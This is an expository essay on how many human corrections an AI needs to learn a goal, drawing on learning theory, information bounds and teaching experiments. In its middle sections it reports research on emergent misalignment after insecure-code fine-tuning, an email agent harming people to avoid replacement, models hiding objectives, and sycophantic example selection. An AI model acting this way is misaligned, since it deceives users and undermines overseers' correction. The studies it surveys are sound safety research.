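The machine needs a way to learn about situations it hasn't asked about. Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, and that the possible loss is proportional to the distance between the two situations.

This assumption isn't enough by itself. Suppose each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and the range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. Each section has its own right action, unrelated to the others. A wrong action is harmless at the edge of a section and carries a 1 in 20,000 risk of catastrophe in the middle, or 1 in 40,000 on average. The machine faces a million situations and asks for help 1,000 times, so it learns the right action in at most 1,000 sections. It guesses in the rest and is wrong about 450,000 times. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly 1 in 77,000, although the mentor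 would have faced no risk. Plaut and colleagues prove that any machine that asks for help in a share of situations that shrinks toward zero can face a problem like this, with its chance of avoiding catastrophe approaching zero as T grows.

The result changes if the mentor's policy belongs to a simple enough class. A class is simple enough if it has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of corrections the best learner needs in the worst case. A finite VC dimension is also enough if the situations are partly random, so that an adversary can't choose them exactly. The machine must be given the class, but not which policy in it the mentor follows.

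The algorithm keeps a weighted list of policies that approximates the class. It asks the mentor at random times and lowers the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer, which limits how often the machine's action differs from the mentor's. To limit how dangerous each wrong action can be, it also asks whenever a situation is unfamiliar, meaning that the mentor has never chosen the machine's intended action in a similar situation.

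If n numbers describe each situation, then over T situations the added risk of catastrophe is at most about T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of requests for help is at most about T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithms. For n = 1 and a million situations, these limits are 0.01 and 100,000. For n = 20, halving the limit on the rate of requests takes about 5 × 10^24 times as many situations, so the theorem guarantees independence only in the very distant future. These limits apply to one algorithm, and a better one might need less help.

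The guarantee also depends on the mentor, because a machine that closely follows a careless mentor will be nearly as careless. Plaut and colleagues argue that if no mentor is safe enough for some high-stakes use, it may be better not to use AI for it.

### Features, planning and fixed goals

Learning a goal takes fewer corrections mainly because a few known features describe the goal. If every state can have its own unrelated reward, Amin and colleagues' lower bound on surprises grows with the number of states. The bound is about 3.5 million at ε = 0.01 for a world with as many states as the mail assistant has situations. If 20 known features describe the reward instead, their upper bound is below 9,000.

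But the list has to include the right features. A developer can guard against leaving one out by including many general-purpose features, as Jin and colleagues did with polynomials of the robot's position. This raises the limit on corrections, which roughly quadruples when the number of features doubles. Brown and colleagues point to another approach, in which the robot detects that its features can't explain what a person is doing and asks for help with the missing one.

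The proofs also assume that the machine plans well. In the ellipsoid argument, the second inequality holds because the machine found the best policy for its guess. If its policy falls short of the best by η, subtracting the inequalities gives only (θ* − c)·(x* − x) > ε − η. The cut is still safe as long as η is no larger than ε. If η is larger, a surprise may result from poor planning rather than a wrong guess, and the machine could discard the true reward. Verification depends on planning even more directly, because a robot that prefers the right outcomes may still choose actions that don't lead to them.

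All these methods assume a fixed target. Xie and colleagues let the user's intent vary from one correction to the next, but only within a fixed set. If the user's goals move outside that set, earlier valid corrections may have already ruled out the new ones.

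## How prior knowledge and richer feedback change the count

Instead of labeling examples, the mail assistant's user could write, "Send mail if I know the recipient, I've read the draft and the attachments are scanned. Otherwise hold it." An assistant that understands this instruction has the right rule without any labeled messages. The lower bounds on labeled examples don't apply to such instructions, but a more general bound, measured in information, applies to every kind of feedback.

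### Counting bits

Suppose that each time the user responds, there are k possible responses. After n responses, the assistant can have received at most k^n different sequences. Each sequence leads it to one final behavior, so if it must be able to reach any of |H| candidates, k^n has to be at least |H|. This gives

n ≥ log2 |H| / log2 k

The numerator is the number of bits needed to single out one candidate, and the denominator is the most bits one response can carry. The bound holds no matter which questions the assistant asks.

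| Feedback | Most bits per response | Minimum responses for lists of required features | Minimum responses for any pattern of sends and holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label on a message the assistant picks | 1 | 20 | 1,048,576 |
| Counterexample the user picks | About 20 | 1 | About 52,000 |
| 20 words from a vocabulary of 1,000 | About 200 | 1 | About 5,200 |

A counterexample can carry 20 bits because the user chooses it from 2^20 messages, but real feedback rarely carries that much. A counterexample that lacks only one unnecessary feature rules out half of the lists, which is one bit. A 20-word instruction also carries less information than the number of possible 20-word strings suggests, because most of those strings aren't instructions.

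An instruction can also rule out many candidates without giving the whole rule. If the user says "exactly three features matter", 1,140 of the 1,048,576 lists remain, and the assistant needs at least 11 labels instead of 20. But "never send a draft I haven't read" leaves half of the lists, so it rules out no more than one good label would.

Language helps much less when any pattern is possible. Describing an arbitrary pattern would take about 105,000 words. A short instruction is enough for the three-feature rule because that rule is one of the relatively few that people can state briefly.

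Prior knowledge lowers the average number of questions. Suppose half of all users want the three-feature rule, and the other half are spread evenly over the remaining lists. The assistant can start by asking whether the user wants the three-feature rule. Half of the users say yes, and the others answer up to 20 more questions. The average falls from 20 questions to about 11, but a user who wants a different list may now have to answer 21.

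### Intent that the machine can't infer

*The Novelty Bottleneck* applies the same idea to whole projects. It treats a project as E separate decisions. The machine can predict what the user wants in some of them, and the user has to specify the rest, a share ν of the total. Checking the work, correcting it and dividing it into pieces cost further effort for each decision (c_v, c_c and c_d), so

human effort = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

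A better machine reduces the human effort a project takes, but unless the machine handles everything, a project twice as long still takes twice the effort. The model doesn't allow effort to grow more slowly than that, such as with the square root of E.

This prediction assumes that ν stays constant. The paper states this assumption, and its simulations build it in by giving every decision the same chance of being new to the machine. The assumption fails for the mail assistant. If the target is a list of required features, an assistant that starts with all 20 on its list needs at most 20 corrections, whether it handles 5,000 messages or 5 million. The share of messages that need a correction falls from at most 0.4% to at most 0.0004%. Machines that learn a goal can have a similar limit on surprises, however many tasks they face. Every new situation remains a surprise only if the answers in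 different situations are unrelated.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* allows for a machine that learns as it works. If the share of new decisions falls as 1/t after t decisions, specifying 5,000 decisions takes about nine units of effort, compared with 1,500 at a constant share of 30%. If the share falls as 1/√t, it takes about 140 units, so effort can also grow at a rate between those two.

The paper argues that no current system learns this way during a task, because agents add to their context without changing their weights. But a rule in the context can settle all later decisions of the same kind if the agent follows it, which the agents in the TellOnce tests often failed to do.

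A better argument for a constant share is that people discover some of their preferences only when they see the work. In the paper's example, a user asks for an app that earns $100,000 a year, which leaves open whether they would accept one that is legally doubtful or that collapses after six months. Longer projects raise more questions of this kind. Effort will grow in proportion to the project if each question needs its own answer, but more slowly if a few principles answer most of them. The paper's evidence doesn't settle which is more common. It consists of productivity studies and benchmark scores, mostly for tools from 2025, and none of them measures how ν changes as a project gets longer.

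When the machine guesses well, checking its decisions takes more effort than specifying them. In a simulation where the machine infers 99% of what the user wants, 5,000 decisions take 50 units of effort to specify and 250 to check. Random checks can reduce the checking effort if the user accepts a fixed failure rate, but even at a rate of 1 in 100, 5,000 decisions could contain about 50 mistakes.

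### The capacity of human feedback

*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) derives a limit on how well a machine can do when human feedback carries little information. It models feedback as a channel with two stages. The person first forms a judgment about what they want and then expresses it, and either stage can lose information. The channel's capacity, C, is at most that of the stage with the lower capacity. Someone who writes fluently but hasn't worked out what they want therefore conveys little information about it.

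Suppose there are M equally likely targets, and the machine loses 1 point whenever it adopts a wrong one. In this simple case, Cao's theorem says that the average loss is at least

1 − (C + 1)/log2 M

where C is in bits. With 2^20 possible lists and a single one-bit label, the machine picks the wrong list at least 90% of the time. Getting the error down to 10% takes at least 17 bits, which one clear instruction can carry.

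Cao concludes that more labels can't reduce the loss below this limit unless the capacity rises. This follows from the model's setup, in which each piece of feedback concerns a newly drawn target and the machine has to act on that piece alone. The machine can learn from more data how people express themselves, but not what this user wants now. If one user gives n labels about a target that stays the same, the total capacity is n bits, and the limit falls to zero at 19 labels. Cao's result therefore fits one-off requests from strangers better than repeated corrections of the same behavior. Cao doesn't measure how much information real feedback carries, leaving that for future work.

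*Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (2026) estimates that one human comparison between two answers carries about one to two bits of information. It predicts that the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to the gap between the human's capacity and the AI's, but only with the logarithm of the accuracy required. It gives no totals, because nobody knows the relevant quantities for large language models.

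### Agreement on many objectives

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, counts the bits that N agents, some human and some artificial, must exchange to agree on M objectives. An objective gives every state of the world a value between 0 and 1. Each agent has private information about the state, and its own prior beliefs. The agents agree when any two of them have estimates of each objective that differ by at most ε, with probability above 1 − δ. According to Nayebi's general lower bound, there are objectives for which every method takes on the order of

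M N² log(1/ε)

bits, even if all the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power.

The proof appears in an earlier version of the paper, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), and starts from pairs of agents. Suppose one human and one AI each have a private number between 0 and 1, and the objective is the average of the two. The human's number can change the average by up to 0.5. If the AI's estimate must be within ε = 0.01 of the average, each possible estimate covers a stretch only 0.02 wide, which is 1/25 of that range. To be close enough 95% of the time, the AI must be able to receive at least 24 different messages from the human, which takes five bits. With 1,000 objectives and unrelated private numbers for each, the human has to send roughly 5,000 bits.

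The proof doesn't establish the factor of N² because it adds up the minimum for every pair of agents, and one message can serve many pairs. With 100 agents there are 4,950 pairs, so five bits per pair would total about 25,000 bits. But 99 agents could each send their number, rounded to 13 bits, to the hundredth agent, who adds them up and sends everyone the total. For the objective in the proof, which is half the sum of all the numbers, this takes about 3,200 bits and brings every pair to within 0.01. The number of bits this method needs grows roughly with N log N.

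These bits also measure something narrower than the effort of specifying values. In Nayebi's model, every agent can already work out an objective's value in any given state, and the agents exchange private information about which state they are in. The bound applies to specifying values only if the user's wishes count as part of that information. Even then, an AI that agrees with its user's estimates might not act on them.

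Shared prior beliefs can greatly reduce the number of messages needed in this model. Nayebi cites a 2005 result by Scott Aaronson that two agents with the same prior beliefs can agree after on the order of 1/(δε²) messages, however many states there are. When prior beliefs differ, Nayebi's own method may need a number of messages proportional to the number of states. Nayebi proves that this kind of growth is unavoidable for one broad class of methods, in which agents first construct a shared prior and no single bit changes their beliefs too abruptly.

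Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable and recommends agreeing on a small set of objectives. This conclusion holds only if human values are numerous and largely unrelated. If a few principles determine most of them, M is small and so is the bound.

### Whether a pointer is enough

Language models learn a lot from ordinary text about what people want, so a user might only have to point to the right part of that knowledge. The forum post *How much alignment data will we need in the long run?* includes this argument in its list of arguments on both sides. Once a model can understand the instruction "be intent aligned", the instruction contains very little information. If a model can represent a billion distinct goals, picking one takes 30 bits.

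Nayebi's bound applies to all the bits a model receives, whether in pretraining or later. A short pointer works only if training has already resolved the same ambiguity, so a defender of the bound can argue that pretraining only changes when the model receives the bits. Still, the total is a poor measure of human effort. Thirty trillion tokens of text contain up to about 10^15 bits, but people wrote most of that text for other reasons, so supplying those bits takes no effort from the user.

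Making sure that the pointer picks out the right idea from several similar ones is harder. A commenter on the same post objected that many policies can achieve the same loss on any set of training data, and that some will be good and some bad. For example, "do what the user wants" and "do what the user will approve of" lead to the same action in most situations. One bit is enough to tell them apart, but if they differ in one situation out of 1,000, the user will need to label about 1,000 random situations on average to get that bit. The counting bound is the number of responses needed when each one carries as much information as possible, and almost all of these labels carry none.

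### What models learn from narrow examples

When several behaviors fit the same examples, experiments can show which one a trained model adopts. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant wrote insecure code without saying so. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new coding tasks. It also gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. With GPT-4.1, the rate of misaligned answers was about 50%.

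The examples fitted both "write insecure code" and "be malicious", and the model's behavior moved partly toward the second. The same code didn't cause similar misalignment when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code, for instance for teaching. The 20% figure comes from eight questions the researchers selected. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that the rate was 6% on a preregistered set of 48 questions.

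That paper also presents evidence that the examples draw on something already in the model. It identifies a small set of directions in the model's internal activity that exist before fine-tuning. Removing them from the activity throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. The examples seem to have pointed the model to an unwanted behavior that it could already produce.

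Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tested whether changing the training schedule could produce a different outcome from the same data. They found no strong case in which a model learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere. They could also use a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict how aligned its answers would be afterward. Training therefore doesn't select arbitrarily among the behaviors that fit the data.

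Broad misalignment doesn't always follow from narrow training. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only two of 12 open models. In most cases, stopping training early avoided it and kept over 90% of task performance. Experiments with a smaller model had led Betley and colleagues to doubt that early stopping would help. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers still disagree about why narrow data has such broad effects, partly because each explanation rests on different models, data and training methods. Until they know why, a developer can't reliably predict what else a set of corrections will change.

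### The same examples under different instructions

Adding a single instruction can change what a model learns from the same examples. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on answers to math questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then used Spanish and capitals on other subjects too. The researchers repeated the training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" added to every example. When tested without that instruction, the new model replied in English but still often used capitals. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behavior in general.

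They used the same method against broad misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced misaligned answers for three data sets, while the models still learned the narrow behavior. In the insecure-code experiment, a placebo instruction that resembled a working one but didn't mention the code's flaws had no such effect. The protection was incomplete, because telling the trained model "You write insecure code" could still bring out misaligned answers.

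A model's earlier training also affects what it learns from examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents that attributed certain cheese preferences to a liking for affordable things, and another on documents that attributed them to a liking for American culture. They then trained both copies on identical examples of the preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. The first copy then favored cheaper options in art, transportation and fashion, while the second favored pro-American political positions.

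Li and colleagues also tested whether the method made an email agent less likely to do harm to avoid being replaced. The misalignment rate fell from 68% to 5% for one model and from 54% to 7% for another. Models trained on the documents needed 10 to 60 times less fine-tuning data to reach the same performance. But the documents came to 41 million tokens, so the method reduces the number of demonstrations needed, not the total amount of data. It can still save human effort, since the documents are synthetic and a person has to write only the specification they discuss. A follow-up post, *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, reports that a similar combination of documents and example chats gave Gemini 3 Flash traits that carried over to new settings.

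Added instructions can also have unexpected effects. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained models to admit factual errors and tested whether they would then admit to hidden objectives. Telling the models during training to admit factual errors made them less likely to admit to hidden objectives. Telling them more broadly to be uncompromisingly honest sometimes made them more likely to, but the results were mixed. The paper concludes that developers will probably have to tune such instructions case by case.

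### Equal on the test, different elsewhere

Trained models can differ even when their developers give them the same examples and instructions. In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues showed that standard training can produce many models that do equally well on held-out test data but behave differently under other conditions. Some of these models differed only in the random numbers that started their training. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) includes a similar result for programs that parse sentences. Two networks of the same type scored 99% and 99.7% on the ordinary test, but 16% and 34.5% on a test of generalization.

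What larger models learn may depend less on chance. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the predictions of language models that differed only in their random starting point. During training, the predictions became more alike, then less alike, and then, only in larger models, slowly more alike again. Predictions converged more reliably for frequent words than for rare ones, so two models that agree on ordinary text may still disagree in unusual cases.

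### What a good guess leaves unproven

A strong prior can hide an instruction's ambiguity. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested coding models on task descriptions that left out necessary details. If a model's programs for the same description behave differently, the user can see that something is missing. But on 50.3% to 73.0% of the incomplete descriptions in one benchmark, depending on the model, all ten programs the model wrote behaved alike. In those cases, asking the model again would not have warned the user, even if its interpretation was wrong.

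Approvals may not reveal a wrong reading either. Suppose the user of the mail assistant thinks there is a 99% chance that the assistant follows the three-feature rule and a 1% chance that it ignores whether the user has read the draft. The user then approves 1,000 of its decisions, all on drafts they have read. Both rules give the same answer on every one of these drafts, so the approvals leave the odds at 99 to 1. The user will probably never have to make a correction, but only because the three-feature rule was already likely before the approvals.

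The 99% figure needs other evidence to support it, such as the assistant's record on a random sample of similar instructions. Prior knowledge can reduce the number of checks as well as corrections, but only if the user knows which mistakes are plausible. This example has only one plausible mistake, so checking one unread draft that meets the other two conditions is enough.

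## How well people find and recognize counterexamples

Someone who wants to know whether the mail assistant ignores unread drafts has to think of showing it an unread draft. The theorems assume that the teacher will think of such tests, knows the target, and never labels an example wrongly. The lowest counts also require the teacher to pick the best possible examples. Experiments on teaching and reasoning show how far people fall short of these assumptions.

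### How people choose examples

In *How Do Humans Teach*, Khan, Zhu and Mutlu (2011) asked 31 people to teach a robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand. Participants arranged photos of objects along a ruler from least to most graspable and labeled each one. They then showed the robot photos and told it the labels, using as few photos as they felt necessary. The robot followed them with its gaze but didn't learn anything.

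This task has a cutoff, like the mail assistant's risk score, so the two objects on either side of the cutoff are enough to specify it. Participants used about eight examples on average, and one used 15. Nobody started near the cutoff. Twenty people started with the object they had rated most graspable, and six with the least graspable. Three people showed only graspable objects, which doesn't rule out that everything is graspable. All three were allowed to explain their choices in their own words, and may have thought the explanation was enough.

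Starting with clear cases makes sense if the learner may not know which feature matters. Khan and colleagues model objects with several features, each scaled from 0 to 1. Only one feature determines the label, with a cutoff at 0.5. The learner picks at random among all the single-feature cutoffs that fit. Suppose the teacher shows a positive example at a and a negative one at b on the relevant feature, and the two examples differ by a total of c on the irrelevant features. The learner's expected error rate is then

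((a − 0.5)² + (0.5 − b)² + c) / (2(a − b + c))

Two examples right next to the cutoff work only if the learner already knows which feature matters. With no irrelevant features, they bring the error close to zero, while two examples at the extremes leave it at 25%. With three irrelevant features, c is about 1 on average, and the extremes give an error of 37.5%. The two examples at the cutoff then give 50%, which is no better than guessing, because nearly every rule that still fits uses an irrelevant feature.

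In *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2014) tested a class close to the mail assistant's. They asked 160 people to teach a program to recognize a type of cartoon face, such as an angry one, which has raised outer brows and a downturned mouth. The faces had 8 or 16 yes/no features, of which two, four or eight mattered. Half the participants were also told the optimal method, which is to show two matching faces that differ in every irrelevant feature and then, for each relevant feature, a near miss that is wrong only in that feature.

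| | No recipe | Recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 80 | 80 |
| Examples ruled out every other rule | 17 | 41 |
| Did so with the fewest possible examples | 1 | 17 |
| Average accuracy after that number of examples | 39% | 82% |

The accuracy figures are low partly because the program answered "not sure" unless all its remaining candidates agreed. Participants decided for themselves when the program had learned the rule, so 63 of the 80 without a recipe stopped while other rules still fitted, even though the screen highlighted the relevant features and the software supplied every label. Of the people with the recipe, 57 reported no trouble following it, but only 17 followed it perfectly, so at least 40 went wrong without noticing.

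The hard part was keeping track of the near misses. An earlier experiment, reported in *Mixed-Initiative Active Learning* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2011), had the machine do this. The person showed it two well-chosen matches, then answered its questions until it had none left. All ten people in this group identified the target, using close to the minimum number of examples.

This division of work makes sense because the person knows which features are irrelevant and can change them all at once. If a machine did this and got a "no", it couldn't determine which change had caused it. Suppose the mail assistant's rules can require or forbid features, and the user has shown it one message that should go out. The assistant would need 20 questions to find the rule by itself, but only three if the user also showed it a second message with the 17 irrelevant features reversed.

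### Looking for cases that would prove a rule wrong

Finding a mistake is different from teaching a rule, because the person doesn't know where the machine's behavior differs from what they want. The psychologist Peter Wason described a well-known test of this kind of search in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (1960). He told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule. They could propose other sets of three numbers, hear whether each set fitted, and announce the rule when they felt highly confident. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order".

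Only six of the 29 students announced the right rule the first time, and 22 announced a wrong one, such as "numbers that go up by two". Those who were right had tried eight sets of numbers on average, while the others had tried fewer than four. After a wrong announcement, the next set students tried still fitted the rule Wason had just rejected more than half the time. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) reports that 21 of the 29 had found the right rule by the end.

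A student who thinks the rule is "goes up by two" will hear "yes" after trying 8, 10, 12 or 20, 22, 24. No example that fits the guess can reveal the mistake, because the guess is narrower than the true rule. Klayman and Ha (1987) call testing a rule on cases where people expect it to hold the *positive test strategy*. It works well when the guess is too broad, because some of those cases will fail.

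The same asymmetry affects someone who tests the mail assistant only on messages that should go out. If the assistant is too strict, it will hold some of them, and the user will notice. If it's too loose and ignores whether the user has read the draft, it will still send all of them correctly, so the user won't notice the error.

In later experiments, people searched better when asked to find two rules, one for "Dax" sets and one for "Med" sets, which are all the rest. Gale and Ball (2006), in *Dual-goal facilitation in Wason's 2–4–6 task*, report that about 20% of people solve the standard task, but more than 60% solve this one. Gorman, Stafford and Goman (1987), in *Disconfirmation and Dual Hypotheses…*, used a harder variant, where the figures were 21% and 88%. People still looked for positive cases, but looking for those of Med made them test the limits of Dax.

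The choice of contrasting example also matters. *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task* (Branchini, Bianchi and Burro, 2025) reviews experiments in which about 75% of people succeeded when shown 6, 4, 2 as an example of Med, but only about 20% did when shown 4, 4, 4. In the paper's own experiment, asking people to list the properties of 2, 4, 6 and then test the opposites nearly doubled the success rate, without making people try more sets. A user of the mail assistant could similarly write down both what it should hold and what it should send, then test both.

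An AI that picks the examples a person sees can hide or expose that person's mistake without saying anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment that varied which examples the AI showed. The true rule was that all three numbers in a set are even. For a person who guessed "goes up by two", one version of the AI was prompted to show sets such as 8, 10, 12, and another to show sets such as 2, 8, 14. Both sets fit the true rule, but only 2, 8, 14 rules out the guess.

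Using language models to search for rules doesn't by itself fix a poor choice of tests, because the models have the same weakness as people. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) analyzed 1,200 rule-discovery games and found that models running a higher share of positive tests were much less likely to succeed. Wrong answers from the model that judged their guesses had a negligible effect.

### Hunting for a model's mistakes

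In 2020, Yixin Nie and colleagues measured how quickly people find mistakes in trained models. They paid people to write statements that a language model would misjudge. The model classified each statement as supported by a given passage, contradicted by it, or neither. Writers needed 3.4 tries and 199 seconds per confirmed mistake against the first model, and 6.4 tries and 355 seconds against a stronger model trained partly on those mistakes.

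These times don't include confirming the mistakes, which was necessary because about half of the apparent counterexamples failed this check. Writers appeared to fool the second model in about 17% of their tries, but other readers confirmed a mistake in only about 8% of all tries.

In 2022, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research measured how long contractors took to find mistakes in a classifier meant to recognize when a passage of fiction described an injury. Contractors took about 20 minutes to find a passage it got wrong, or 13 minutes with a tool that suggested changes to the text. After the researchers trained the classifier on the passages found earlier, the times rose to 44 minutes without the tool and 26 with it. Each round of correction made the remaining mistakes harder to find. If a searcher finds nothing in an hour, the model may therefore make few mistakes, or its mistakes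 may be hard to find.

A language model can also write the tests, so the person only has to judge them. In Marco Tulio Ribeiro and Scott Lundberg's AdaTest (2022), the person marks the generated tests that reveal real mistakes, and the model writes more like them. Ribeiro and Lundberg found that people were five to ten times as effective at finding bugs with AdaTest as with existing methods.

TiCoder, which Sarah Fakhoury and colleagues tested in 2024, uses generated tests to find out what a programmer wants. It writes several candidate programs, finds an input on which their outputs may differ, and asks the programmer whether a given output is right. Each answer eliminates some candidates. In a study with 15 programmers, those who used TiCoder judged the generated code more accurately and with less mental effort. With an idealized user who always answered correctly, asking up to five questions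 raised the share of tasks that its first-choice program solved by about 46 percentage points on average. Real programmers would gain less if they sometimes approved a wrong output.

### When people can't tell right from wrong

Corrections can only teach an AI what the person judges to be right. Suppose a user can't tell whether a message with unscanned attachments should go out, and approves whatever the assistant does with it. The lists "known recipient, read draft" and "known recipient, read draft, scanned attachments" differ only on such messages, so no number of checks will show which list is right. If the user were unsure only about long messages, checks on shorter ones would still identify the right list. For each wrong candidate, the user needs to be able to judge at least one message on which it fails.

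Occasional slips are less serious, because repetition can correct them. Suppose each judgment is wrong with probability p, which is below one half, and the errors are independent. If m people judge the same output, they expect pm errors, and the majority is wrong only if at least m/2 of them err. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, this happens with probability at most

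e^(−2m(1/2 − p)²)

For N checks, the chance that any majority is wrong is at most N times this. To keep it below δ, it is enough that

m ≥ ln(N/δ) / (2(1/2 − p)²)

The mail assistant's list takes 20 checks with perfect answers. With δ = 5%, the formula gives these numbers:

| Errors per judgment | Judgments per check | Total for 20 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19 | 380 |
| 30% | 75 | 1,500 |
| 40% | 300 | 6,000 |
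| 45% | 1,199 | 23,980 |

The formula overestimates how many judgments are needed. An exact calculation for a 10% error rate shows that nine judgments per check are enough, or 180 in total. Better questions could reduce the total further, but not to 20, because an answer that is wrong 10% of the time gives at most 0.53 bits of information. At that rate, identifying one of 2^20 equally likely lists with 95% reliability takes at least 36 answers.

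Missed mistakes add much less work when the aim is only to estimate a failure rate. If the failure rate is ε and a reviewer overlooks a fraction p of all mistakes at random, a random check reveals a mistake with probability ε(1 − p) instead of ε, so the number of clean checks needed is divided by 1 − p. For a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and a reviewer who overlooks 10% of mistakes, the number rises from 30,000 to about 33,000. If the reviewer also objects to 10% of correct outputs, someone has to recheck about 3,000 of them.

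All these calculations fail if people make the same errors. If most people misread a certain kind of contract clause, asking more people makes the majority answer more likely to be wrong. Asking one person repeatedly has the same problem, because they may repeat their mistake.

People may also learn to judge cases they couldn't judge at first. *Active Learning with Oracle Epiphany* (2016), according to the summary in University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Using Machine Learning to Understand and Enhance Human Learning Capacity*, analyzes a teacher who initially can't answer questions about one region of inputs. After seeing several of these questions, the teacher works out how to answer them all. The first few produce no labels, but they help the teacher learn to answer.

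### When the intention changes

The teacher in that model discovers a fixed answer, but people also change what they want. Shreya Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine practitioners use a tool that helped them write criteria for judging a language model's outputs. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading led them to revise the criteria, which Shankar and colleagues call *criteria drift*. Some criteria seemed to depend on which outputs people had seen, so someone who saw other outputs might have settled on different criteria. Two labels from the same user can therefore contradict each other even if neither was a mistake.

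People in a group also disagree with each other. When OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models in 2022, its labelers agreed about 73% of the time on which of two answers was better. A majority vote can settle each case, but the decisions may not form a rule the machine can follow. Suppose three people share the mail assistant. One requires only that the recipient is known, another only that the draft has been read, and the third only that the attachments have been scanned. By majority vote, the assistant should send any message that meets at least two of these three requirements.

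No list of required features matches the majority's decisions. A message with just the first two features should go out, so scanned attachments can't be on the list. The other two pairs rule out the remaining features in the same way, which leaves only the empty list. The empty list sends everything, but the majority would hold a message with only a known recipient. These four correctly labeled examples therefore rule out every candidate rule, even though each person's own rule was among them.

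Writing an intention down doesn't guarantee that it's coherent or complete. Booth (2024), in *Building Blocks for Human-AI Alignment*, found that experts often write reward functions that don't capture what they mean, even in a trivial setting. In 2025, Jifan Zhang and colleagues generated more than 300,000 requests that forced language models to choose between values that developers' written specifications endorse. Twelve leading models gave significantly different responses to more than 70,000 of them. These disagreements helped the researchers find passages in the specifications where principles conflicted or the text left too much open. Someone reading the principles one at a time could easily miss such conflicts, because each principle looks reasonable until a case puts it in conflict with another.

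A machine can also reveal a missing requirement by trying to state the whole specification. *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (Kappelmann, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2026) is about how Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, prints formulas. Isabelle attaches types to symbols, such as number or list. It must print enough types to read the formula back unchanged, but unnecessary ones make the formula hard to read. An expert wrote a specification and proofs by hand while an AI agent using Claude Opus 4.6 independently drafted its own.

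The expert realized only after hearing about the AI's draft that the specification had to require every printed type to be necessary. Without this requirement, a program that printed every type would have met the specification. The requirement had seemed trivial because the existing algorithm removes types until its own test allows no more removals. But that test might have been too strict and kept types that were unnecessary for the formula.

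People also had to correct the AI, whose first version of the missing requirement had a loophole that made the requirement true whatever the algorithm did. Human reviewers caught significant flaws that the AI had missed when reviewing its own work. The AI's document took two hours of computing, $70 and a day of human review, compared with about five days for the human version, which Kappelmann and colleagues judged clearer. The example shows that people can recognize a requirement as their own once they see it, even if they would never have thought to write it down.

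### Turning corrections into approved rules

If people's intentions change while they work, a machine shouldn't treat every correction as a permanent instruction. Castle and Rubeck (2026), in *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches*, propose a procedure for coding agents that keeps the user's policy in a written document, separate from the code:

1. A reviewer objects to an output and supplies the right one.
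2. If the document already requires the right output, the agent repairs the code and leaves the policy alone.
3. Otherwise, an authorized person decides whether to accept the correction. If they accept it, the agent must add the narrowest general rule that the case supports, and the person reviews the new wording.
4. The agent reruns selected earlier cases. A person or a capable model compares the results with the document before anyone moves on to the next case.

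An approval step gives people a chance to catch slips, such as the wrong key press that made a simulated drone permanently discard the right safety limit. It also makes the user decide how broadly a correction applies. If a user objects to an unread draft being sent to a client, the objection fits both "hold unread drafts" and "hold unread drafts to clients". Choosing the wrong rule can do more damage than mislabeling one case, because the rule applies to every later case.

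Castle and Rubeck tried the procedure on a made-up application that recommends cat breeds. The initial policy ranked breeds by the owner's preferences, so the program recommended a fluffy Persian to someone with an allergy. Under the corrected policy, preferences never override a hard rule. Eight of 14 prepared cases revealed gaps or mistakes in the policy. A program rebuilt from the revised policy document passed 17 of 21 withheld cases, while one rebuilt from the original document plus the eight raw examples passed 14.

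That is weak evidence that written rules carry over better than examples, because it comes from one model, one application and one order of cases. The right answers were also fixed in advance, so the experiment didn't test whether real people approve good rules. In a separate run, the model received the complete policy at the start and passed all 21 withheld cases. A user who already knows the whole policy does better writing it down than revealing it through corrections.

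### Which bounds survive a moving target

The lower bounds still apply to the behavior the user finally settles on. To specify that behavior with labels alone, the user needs a teaching set for it, and examples labeled under an earlier intention count toward that set only if their labels are still correct.

The upper bounds need an extra term for changes of mind. Suppose a machine makes at most d mistakes on any fixed target in its class. If it makes d + 1, the target must have changed, so it forgets everything and starts again. Each restart uses up at least one change. If the target changes k times and always stays in the class, there are at most k restarts and the total number of corrections is at most

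k(d + 1) + d

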